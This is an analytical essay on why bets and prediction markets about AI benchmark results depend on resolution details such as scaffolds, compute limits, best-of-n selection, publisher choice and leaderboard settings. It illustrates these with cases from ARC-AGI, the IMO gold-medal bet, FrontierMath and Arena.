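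Tracks like these settle a bet only if the bettors know which track the bet covers. In the summer of 2025, a forecaster bet that AI would do well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize had released that March. xAI's new model, Grok 4, then did well on the public leaderboard, but the market price didn't move. The forecaster grew suspicious, read the terms and found that the market covered only the prize competition, where entrants had about $50 of computing per submission and couldn't use Grok.

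One Manifold market made this mistake easy. It was called *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?* in July 2025, and a trader noticed that the title didn't seem to match the terms, which tied it to the winner of the Top Score Prize. The market later carried a clearer name, *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, and it resolved no on 5 December. On that date the answer depended entirely on the track:

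| What was tested on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the prize competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Best scaffold, built on Gemini 3 Pro by the company Poetiq | 54% | $30 |

The competition figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, and the other two figures come from ARC Prize's review of the year. A market on the best verified score from any system would have resolved yes.

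### The price of o3's score

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize published scores for o3, a new OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained the tested version on ARC's public training puzzles. ARC Prize ran it on 100 semi-private puzzles at two levels of computing. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of about $20 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle and 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%.

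The extra computing halved the number of puzzles o3 failed. At the same price per unit of computing, it would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle, or $344,000 for all 100. o3 gained 12 points from a little over seven doublings of computing, which is less per doubling than Greenblatt gained, though o3 had fewer puzzles left to solve.

The traders' objection to scripts was weaker this time, because OpenAI had supplied the whole system. But the system still needed a way to turn 1,024 samples into an answer, as Greenblatt's voting step had done. A rule that bars scaffolds but counts whatever the developer does internally treats similar methods differently depending on who owns them.

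When a bet's threshold falls between o3's two scores, the outcome depends on how much spending the bet allows. A small Metaculus question, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), resolved to 20 December 2024. Only the expensive run had passed 85%, and it exceeded the public leaderboard's spending limit. If the question had required a result within that limit, o3 would not have met the threshold.

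Even a dollar limit is inexact when the model isn't yet on sale. ARC Prize had to guess o3's price, and in 2025 it raised its estimates about tenfold after OpenAI published the price of a comparable model. At the revised estimate of $200 a puzzle, the cheaper run would also have exceeded the limit.

### ARC scores and costs in late 2026

The offline competition has now caught up, though entrants still face limits on hardware and time. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with a winning score of 24% the year before, and that four teams passed 85%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors. Several copies of an open model write and test programs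 and another reviews their answers, much as in Greenblatt's method. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

The argument about surrounding software has moved to ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It consists of small games with no instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline, so 50% doesn't mean the model finished half the games. ARC Prize tests models with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a Provider Adapter, the model keeps its private reasoning between moves, and software condenses the history when it gets too long.

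| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

The September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest are from Faisal. The outcome of a bet on which company leads ARC-AGI-3 could easily depend on the harness, since Anthropic has the highest Standard score and OpenAI has the only 100%. OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

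OpenAI had argued for such a harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI changed those two settings and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but it has a good case, because ChatGPT uses the new settings and they contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize also has a good reason to prefer a plain harness, because a generic setup makes it easier to compare companies and see where a model falls short. The adapter is the better choice for a bettor who cares about what customers get.

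Other scaffolds are closer to Greenblatt's script. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. They reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, so the figure includes some selection. ARC Prize lists results like these on a separate board, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported. A bet that counted every scaffold would also count ARC Prize's own entry on that board, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% with what ARC Prize describes as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness".

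ARC Prize now lists a cost beside most scores, but the figures need to be read carefully. The community board lists $40,000 for Greenblatt's 43%, four times the limit on the track he had entered, with no explanation for the difference. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it is limited to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, yet it includes Astra at $26,098 for its best Standard run and $18,817 for the 99.9% score. A higher cost also doesn't always mean more effort. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and scored 38.6%, because it needed more moves to finish the games. A $30,000 limit would have excluded that run but allowed the one that scored 62.7%.

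## The mathematics olympiad gold medal: time limits, parallel attempts and who tries

ARC Prize tries to control effort by capping what entrants spend. A well-known bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, capped time instead and did not limit spending. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and have to write full proofs. Each proof earns up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold.

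### The terms

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both study the risks of advanced AI, and they disagree about how predictable its progress will be. In late 2021 they looked for a forecast on which they clearly differed, and they found that they disagreed about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI could win at any contest from 2022 to 2025, but it had to be built before that contest.

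The other conditions were the "time controls etc." of the *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposal for testing AI on the contest. An AI would get the same four and a half hours as human contestants for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing during that time but no internet. The problems and proofs had to be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the AI had to be open source and public before the contest began.

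The "etc." covered less than it seemed to. Yudkowsky had already called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" because it could make a forecast false even if the technical ability existed. Christiano later told traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede for proofs in either Lean or ordinary language.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" instead of money. They measured it in bits, and one bit doubles a forecaster's credibility relative to the other's. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16 ÷ 8), or 1 bit. Christiano had given the opposite outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, so if no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought that doubling anyone's credibility was far too much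 for a question neither man had studied closely. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds by less.

Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He would rather have picked the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure.

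Commenters pointed out that the procedure was weak because it judged problems by how hard they are for people. A program that grinds through algebra can solve some inequalities that good students can't. Christiano guessed that such a problem had a 10% chance of being in the hardest slot, and that a serious effort would then have a 50% chance of solving it. He admitted that this alone came to more than 4%. Yudkowsky gave no figure, so Christiano's forecast never became a bet.

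### Two markets on one medal

Manifold hosted a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with about 2,900 traders. It would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A smaller Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, used detailed written rules instead.

| Term | Acknowledgement market | Detailed-rules market |
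|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a yes | Either bettor acknowledges success | Reliable publications report a gold-medal score |
| Contest | Several years at first, later only 2025 | Only 2025 |
| Time | The Grand Challenge's "time controls etc." | 4.5 hours for each set of three problems |
| Computing | Not mentioned | No limit within the 4.5 hours |
| Format | Lean or ordinary language, as Christiano clarified | Lean or ordinary language |
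| Keeping the problems secret from the AI | It must be built before the contest | It must not have had access to the problems |
| Reporting deadline | None, beyond the end of 2025 | One month after the contest (20 August) |

The acknowledgement market could adapt to surprises, but traders had to guess what two people would say. One trader feared that a bettor might declare the forecast right in spirit but technically wrong. Manifold opened a version with sweepstakes prizes, then closed it because, according to the comments, the criteria were "not really good enough" for that kind of market.

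The detailed rules did not limit the number of attempts. One trader pointed out that students get a single chance at each problem, and hoped that nobody would judge the AI on pass@k. Another replied that for proofs in ordinary language there would be only one attempt, because nobody would grade ten. Graders would probably refuse to grade ten, but a company can have its model write a thousand proofs at once and submit only the one it chooses. The rules allowed this because they set no limit on computing.

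### Whether the 2024 contest could still count

In early 2025, a trader called AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 problems instead of waiting for July. An argument followed in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* about whether a gold score would settle the market.

AdamK thought it should. The original bet listed the 2024 contest, and if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen the problems, they would be as new to it as they had been to the students. Eric Neyman, who had bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on no, replied that the AI had to be built before the contest, and o3-mini wasn't. He argued that if a model got gold on the 2024 paper but no model built before July 2025 got gold on the 2025 one, the answer would plainly be no.

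Neyman had the better reading of the terms. The clause he relied on is useful because a model finished before the contest can't have been trained on the solutions. They go online soon after each contest, so a model trained later may have been trained on them. Only its developer can check, and a developer that wants to announce a gold medal is a poor judge of its own training data.

Christiano settled the matter by writing that he would now judge "based only on the 2025 IMO". Another trader worked out that an AI built before the contest could still win the market if its developer announced the result months later. That announcement would have come too late for the detailed-rules market.

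### The chance that nobody would try

Someone has to enter an AI in the contest, or run it on the problems, before anyone can say that it earned gold. For a market that needs a reported result,

P(yes) = P(someone makes a serious attempt and reports it) × P(gold, given such an attempt).

Traders took the first factor seriously. The acknowledgement market had traded above 80% early in 2025. By one forecaster's account, the odds fell from about 50% to about 26% in the week before the result because there was no news of anyone trying. AI systems hadn't become worse at mathematics that week, and if traders still thought a serious attempt would succeed 65% of the time, the fall means that they cut their estimate of the chance of an attempt from 77% to 40%.

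Doubts about the models' ability probably explain part of the longer decline. In March, leading models scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American team. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released shortly afterwards, scored about 25%, and traders argued over whether its training data had included the problems.

The worry about attempts was reasonable. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's entry came from a team of three who started only a few months before the contest, in what one of them, Alexander Wei, called a "mad dash". If they had been working on something else, OpenAI might not have had a result to report.

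The two markets also differed in how they handled a missing report. The detailed-rules market would have resolved no without a report by 20 August. The original bet was on whether an AI was "able" to win gold, which could be true even if nobody ran the test, but then neither bettor would have had anything to acknowledge.

### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025 and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Each had solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold.

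| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System | Experimental reasoning model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists chosen by OpenAI | IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' work |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Extra help | No tools or internet | A collection of good solutions to earlier problems, plus general hints |
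| Parallel attempts | Number not given | "Parallel thinking", number not given |
| Selection | Method not given | Combines several possible solutions, details not given |
| Computing | Hours of thinking, amount not given | Amount not given |

The Google column comes from *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), which describes a system that explores several solutions at once and combines them before answering. OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that her team had increased thinking time from minutes to hours. OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6, which Wei took as a sign that it had detected its failure. Neither company gave enough detail to estimate how often one unselected attempt would have succeeded.

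Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's 35 points. But the IMO checked only the answers, not the system or process that produced them. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the computing used or rule out human involvement.

Some people who marked the contest were unhappy about how companies got their results graded. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and discuss scripts with team leaders and each other to keep marks consistent. Another grader's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), objects to companies calling their results "officially graded" and asks for an outside arbiter to set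 the conditions in future.

The marking mattered because losing one point on any of the five proofs would have dropped either company's score to silver. That is a good reason to prefer the contest's own coordinators to graders a company picked. But both companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could look for mistakes. Google's result would also have been enough to settle the bet without OpenAI's.

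### MathArena's best of 32

Anyone who tried the public models that month would have seen much weaker results. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on new competitions, before the problems can get into their training data. Of the public models it tested on the 2025 IMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with about 31%, or 13 points.

Even that score took 128 solutions per problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that MathArena graded four answers to each problem, each chosen from 32 solutions by a knockout tournament. The model compared its own solutions in pairs and kept the one it preferred each time until one was left. MathArena reported that this selection raised scores significantly.

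A best-of-32 score therefore measures both how well a model writes proofs and how well it judges them. When exactly one of the 32 solutions is correct, it has to win five rounds. If the model prefers a correct proof to a wrong one 80% of the time, the correct one wins the tournament with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the model can't tell them apart, the probability is 3%, the same as a user's chance of getting the correct solution by asking once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31% is therefore likely to be well above what it would have scored with a single attempt.

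The 13-point score isn't comparable with the companies' 35 points either. Each company submitted one proof per problem, rather than MathArena's four, but nobody outside the companies knew how many drafts each proof had been selected from. The gap between 13 and 35 points could reflect some unknown mix of better models, more computing and better selection.

Better elicitation could account for much of it. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) used a scaffold to get the same public model to solve five of the six problems correctly, with no further training. Five solutions are worth 35 points, or 83%, so the elicitation gap between their setup and MathArena's was about 52 percentage points.

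Gemini 2.5 Pro was on sale before the contest, so Huang and Yang's result suggests that an AI "built before the IMO" could win gold. But they posted their work on 21 July, when the problems were already public. If the scaffold counts as part of the AI, as Harding and Sharadin suggest for complex scaffolds, the date of the scaffold also matters, and the bet's terms mentioned only the AI.

### Tao's argument about the students

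Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He imagined a team leader who changes the rules for six students. The leader might give them days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in an easier form, or let them use textbooks, software and the internet. The leader might also let them work on each problem together and give them hints when they got stuck, submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought a team that couldn't count on bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

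A simple calculation supports his point. A student working alone with a 30% chance of solving each of five problems would solve all five about once in 400 contests. If six such students work independently and the leader always recognises a correct answer, the team has an 88% chance of solving each problem and a 53% chance of solving all five.

Most of Tao's changes have a counterpart in AI testing. Google's 2024 entry, which reached silver, took two to three days, and experts first translated the problems into Lean. The 2025 entry worked from the original wording within the time limit, but it was given hints and past solutions, and it used parallel thinking. Riehl compares best-of-n to several students working separately and submitting only their best solution. According to the Himalaya Times (2025), the IMO said that companies had "privately tested" models on the problems, so a company that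 did badly could also have withdrawn without announcing its result.

There is still a strong case for counting the result. Christiano and Yudkowsky's rules set no limit on computing, so they in effect allowed the AI to work as a team. Running many copies at once is also a normal way to use software. Most teenagers would score nothing even if the leader gave them every kind of help except the answers, because choosing the best of six failed proofs doesn't produce a correct one. And a published proof is no less correct if another company tried and failed in secret.

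Tao's argument is much more damaging to comparisons. Scientific American wrote that only 26 of 630 contestants outperformed OpenAI's system. That comparison ranks students who worked alone against a system that may have made thousands of attempts. Concluding from two scores of 35 that the two companies' models were equally good would be just as risky, because one might have used a hundred times as much computing as the other. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results from any company that hadn't disclosed its method before the contest. That rule is sensible for comparing systems, but it is stricter than the one the bettors had chosen.

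### How the bets came out

The acknowledgement market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved yes. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, so Yudkowsky won his bit of credit. The detailed rules also pointed to yes, since OpenAI had reported a gold score achieved within the time limit and without the internet, and the press had covered it well before 20 August.

Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem fared better. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so his procedure selected problem 6, which neither company's AI solved.

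The choice of problems strongly influenced both outcomes. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and problem 6 at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Christiano had written in 2022 that with four contests to choose from, one would probably be fairly easy, and that this accounted for most of his probability of gold. Epoch AI concluded that the medals were evidence more of better reliability than of new abilities, because the systems had produced five complete proofs with a single submission each.

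People who followed the Grand Challenge refused to count the result because the winning systems were proprietary and didn't use Lean. When someone suggested relaxing the challenge's conditions, Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, replied that "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard added that promoting open-source methods and computer-checked proofs had been the whole point.

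Their refusal affected people who had bet real money. Struct's *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* shows a market with about $1 million in trades. According to its first sentence, the market would resolve yes if "any AI gets a gold medal", but the text then named the Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics as the resolution sources. In late trades, no sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar, while traders who bet yes on Manifold had already collected.

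At the 2026 contest, models from Huawei and RedNote each scored a perfect 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a cheap open model beat the gold threshold by one point.

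## Bets settled by a published benchmark score

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet needed somebody to try the olympiad problems and report the result. Other bettors settle the bet by a published score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. They don't have to pay for tests or appoint a judge, and they avoid disputes over details such as the colour of a basketball. An outside testing group usually doesn't know about the bet, so it has no reason to favour either side.

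Whoever publishes a benchmark score also chooses the prompt, the settings and the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The programs use different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with one open model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, those differences could be due to chance, but a bet with a threshold of 77% could still have been won or lost depending on which score was published.

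The scaffold matters more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Publishers also decide what to do about tasks they can't run. OpenAI tested o3 and a smaller model on 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems. A score of 70% on those 477 tasks would fall to 67% if the 23 missing tasks were counted as failures.

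If the terms accept anybody's published score, the highest one counts, so the bet is much like an any-prompt bet in which every AI company is searching for good settings. Random error also makes the highest score more likely to pass. If a model averages 89%, the threshold is 90% and each published result has a random error of about 1.5 points, a single result has a 25% chance of passing, but ten independent results will very probably include one that does. A bet that names one publisher and one setup is closer to a fixed-prompt bet.

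### The Barnett and Besiroglu offer

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away. Two sceptical forecasters replied with an offer to bet up to $1,000. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by the deadline. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most tasks.)

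| Milestone | Evidence the terms required |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | A public document |
| A training run using over 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of hardware | A credible estimate, at cloud-computing prices |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | A public document |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | A public document, counting one program per problem |
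| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | Christiano's criteria, minus the open-source rule |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | A credible video or report, with an error rate below 1% |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Figures from Tesla that include mistakes a human driver prevented |

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and the LessWrong user Tomás B. took the bet for $500 a side. For a deadline in 2030 they offered odds of 3 to 1 in their own favour, so Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% confident to expect a profit. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

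One commenter complained that the offer didn't test the post it answered, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to bet at odds that require a probability of 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should have found them likely. His answer is reasonable for the benchmark milestones but weaker for the dishwashing and driving ones, since an AI could be dangerous without being good at either task.

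The "public document" clause didn't require an independent test, so a company's own announcement would count. But Barnett and Besiroglu excluded results that broke the benchmark's original rules or came from a model trained on the test questions. The more generous phrase "model or ensemble of models" would have let a developer use whichever model was best at each MMLU subject, and pass even if no single model scored over 80% on all 57.

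### Minerva's two scores on MATH

At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model trained on scientific and mathematical text. The previous record on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. Google reported the largest Minerva solved 33.6% of the problems when it gave one answer to each. When Google sampled 64 answers to each problem and submitted the most common one, the score rose to 50.3%.

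This selection method is called majority voting, and Greenblatt's script chose its ARC answers in much the same way. It works well when a model's correct answers agree and its wrong answers vary. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win a vote among 64 samples at least about 97% of the time. But if the model makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, the same vote lowers the chance of a right answer from 30% to about 17%.

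Suppose two people had bet that Minerva's score on MATH would be above 40%. The bet would resolve as no under Google's single-answer result and as yes under its majority-vote result, even though the model and questions were the same. Specifying "single-answer score" would have prevented the argument. The distinction is easy to miss. For example, a commenter on the Barnett and Besiroglu bet cited Minerva's "50%+ accuracy" without mentioning the majority vote.

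Barnett and Besiroglu's own terms left this gap for MATH. For APPS, they specified "top-1" accuracy and explained that it ruled out generating several outputs and picking the best. For MATH, they asked only for an "average accuracy score", so a literal reader could conclude that voting was allowed, especially since the terms accepted an ensemble of models. In May 2024 Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for mathematics, without using tools, scored 80.6% with a single answer and 91.1% when it selected from 256 solutions. The bet's actual threshold was 90%, but both men had already conceded, so nobody had to rule on whether the higher score counted.

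Minerva led Barnett to cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, so he expected to break even on both. He had downloaded MATH and found that many of its problems were routine, and that the 6.9% record came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A commenter concluded instead that models that existed in April 2022 could have scored much higher if anyone had prompted and trained them properly. Both explanations are plausible. Either way, nobody had tried very hard to get a high score, so the published record was a poor guide to what the best models of the time could do.

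### Two early concessions

By late 2022 Barnett expected to lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks, as he wrote in the comments on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. An undated copy of the page shows traders giving the pair an 8% chance of winning the 2026 bet.

GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU at its launch, and commenters began saying that the bet was nearly over. Barnett pointed out that the terms required over 80% on every task and asked whether OpenAI had published the score for each task. The average couldn't settle the bet, because a model that gets 90% on fifty tasks and 61% on the other seven also averages 86.4%.

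Another commenter thought a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might meet the $1 billion milestone. Barnett answered that the money had to be spent on a single training run. He was right under the terms, which applied to the cost of the run and not the machine, but the milestone's summary was easy to misread because it mentioned "hardware that would cost $1bn". Barnett added that he was thinking of conceding because he didn't look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

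Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, and both paid. AI had not clearly reached any of the milestones by either date. They paid based on a forecast of future scores, which avoided a dispute but meant that the written criteria never decided the outcome.

The forecast was right. The other side needed two milestones, and single-answer scores on MATH passed 90% later in 2024, followed by the olympiad gold medals in July 2025. Barnett and Besiroglu's best remaining defence would have been that the models had trained on MATH's test questions. A commenter on the bet cited a 2024 paper as evidence of this, because it found that models did worse when the numbers in the problems were changed. Someone pointed out in reply that changing the numbers can make a problem harder for people too, and that GPT and Claude had done about as well on a fresh imitation of an easier test.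 So there was some evidence of contamination, but not enough to throw out the result.

The other milestones remained unclear. Developers usually published only their average MMLU score and rarely disclosed what a training run cost. Many had moved from APPS to newer tests, and Barnett had learned from a DeepMind paper that a program could pass all of the APPS test cases and still be wrong. The driving milestone depended on Tesla choosing to publish an unusual statistic, and the dishes milestone required a detailed report that robot makers had little reason to write. A bet that required three milestones could have ended in a long dispute about missing documents.

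### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a score on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take specialists hours or days. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Mark Chen said o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, saw the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

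Epoch AI offered several possible causes for the 15-point gap between its score for o3 and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or let the model think for longer, and the two organisations had used different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. OpenAI had also tested a version of o3 that used more compute than the one it later sold. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four standard errors with that many problems. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each of the other causes contributed.

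OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana noted. OpenAI had published two numbers for two levels of effort, as Google had with Minerva, and most people remembered the higher one. A bet that o3 would score above 20% on FrontierMath would have resolved yes on OpenAI's headline score and no on Epoch AI's test.

Counting only first attempts wouldn't have closed the gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of the problems "on the first attempt" when it could run Python programs. Epoch AI got 11% from the same model. A first attempt can still involve a lot of computing and a scaffold that nobody else can inspect.

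Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI is therefore the better choice of publisher for a bet, particularly if the bet uses those 50 problems, though OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained on the others.

### When the published number changes

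A bet that names Epoch AI as its source still leaves open which version of the test counts. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, most of which it corrected and the rest of which it removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models kept similar rankings but all scored higher. Someone who had bet that a model would reach a given score could therefore have won because the answer keys improved, though a bet on rankings would hardly have been affected.

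Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes its test conditions in enough detail for bettors to adopt them. The page includes the full prompt and lists the software the model can use. The model can use up to a million tokens per problem and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

Companies sometimes revise their own figures within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page on which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The page also listed scores for two older models on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath:

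| Copy of the page | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, early afternoon | 87.8% | 83% | Fable |
| 3 September, early evening | 78% | 80.5% | Sol |
| 4 September | 83% | 83% | Tie |

A bet on which of the two did better would have had three different results in about a day. The changes look large partly because Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points and Fable's ten-point drop is four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models properly. Its page also carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so a bet settled by such a page depends on the score at the most favourable setting the company tried.

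### Contracts on a chatbot leaderboard

People have bet much larger sums on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a leaderboard with no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Because ordinary users write the prompts, Arena comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring what they get. The site's operators still decide how to turn votes into scores.

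In the basic method, each model has a strength s, and the probability that model A beats model B is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

The operators choose the strengths that best fit the votes. Voters may favour an answer because it is longer or has more headings, so LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced "style control". It adds a term for differences in style to s_A − s_B. For length, the term starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so answers of 600 and 200 tokens give 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5. The method then uses the votes to estimate how much that difference affects voters' choices.

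Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and voters' preference for length adds 0.4 to its side of the formula. That model will win 60% of their matches and rank higher, unless style control is on, in which case the formula attributes the extra wins to length and the models tie. Both rankings are valid, since the first measures which answers people prefer and the second estimates which they would prefer if the styles matched.

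Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* shows a contract from 2025 with about $2 million in trades by more than 3,500 people. The contract paid according to which company owned the model with the highest score at noon Eastern Time, with style control off. An arbitrary but unambiguous rule broke ties in favor of the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so Google would beat xAI.

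For 30 September, traders could buy contracts based on the leaderboard with style control either on or off. Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* describes one with it off, and Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30* describes one with it on. Both used the same leaderboard at the same minute, but they could have paid out on different companies. Style control was the default by then, though it had originally been optional. An older contract that named only "the leaderboard" would have changed meaning when the default changed.

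A precise rule for reading the leaderboard doesn't control which models appear on it. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that reached second place. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site added the publicly released version, which ranked far lower, and tightened its policies. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but according to Forlini, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" its results. If the customised version had come first, a contract on "the company which owns the model which has the highest arena score" would have paid out on Meta, because that wording doesn't require the model to be publicly available.

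## Bets on expert-level work decided by a panel

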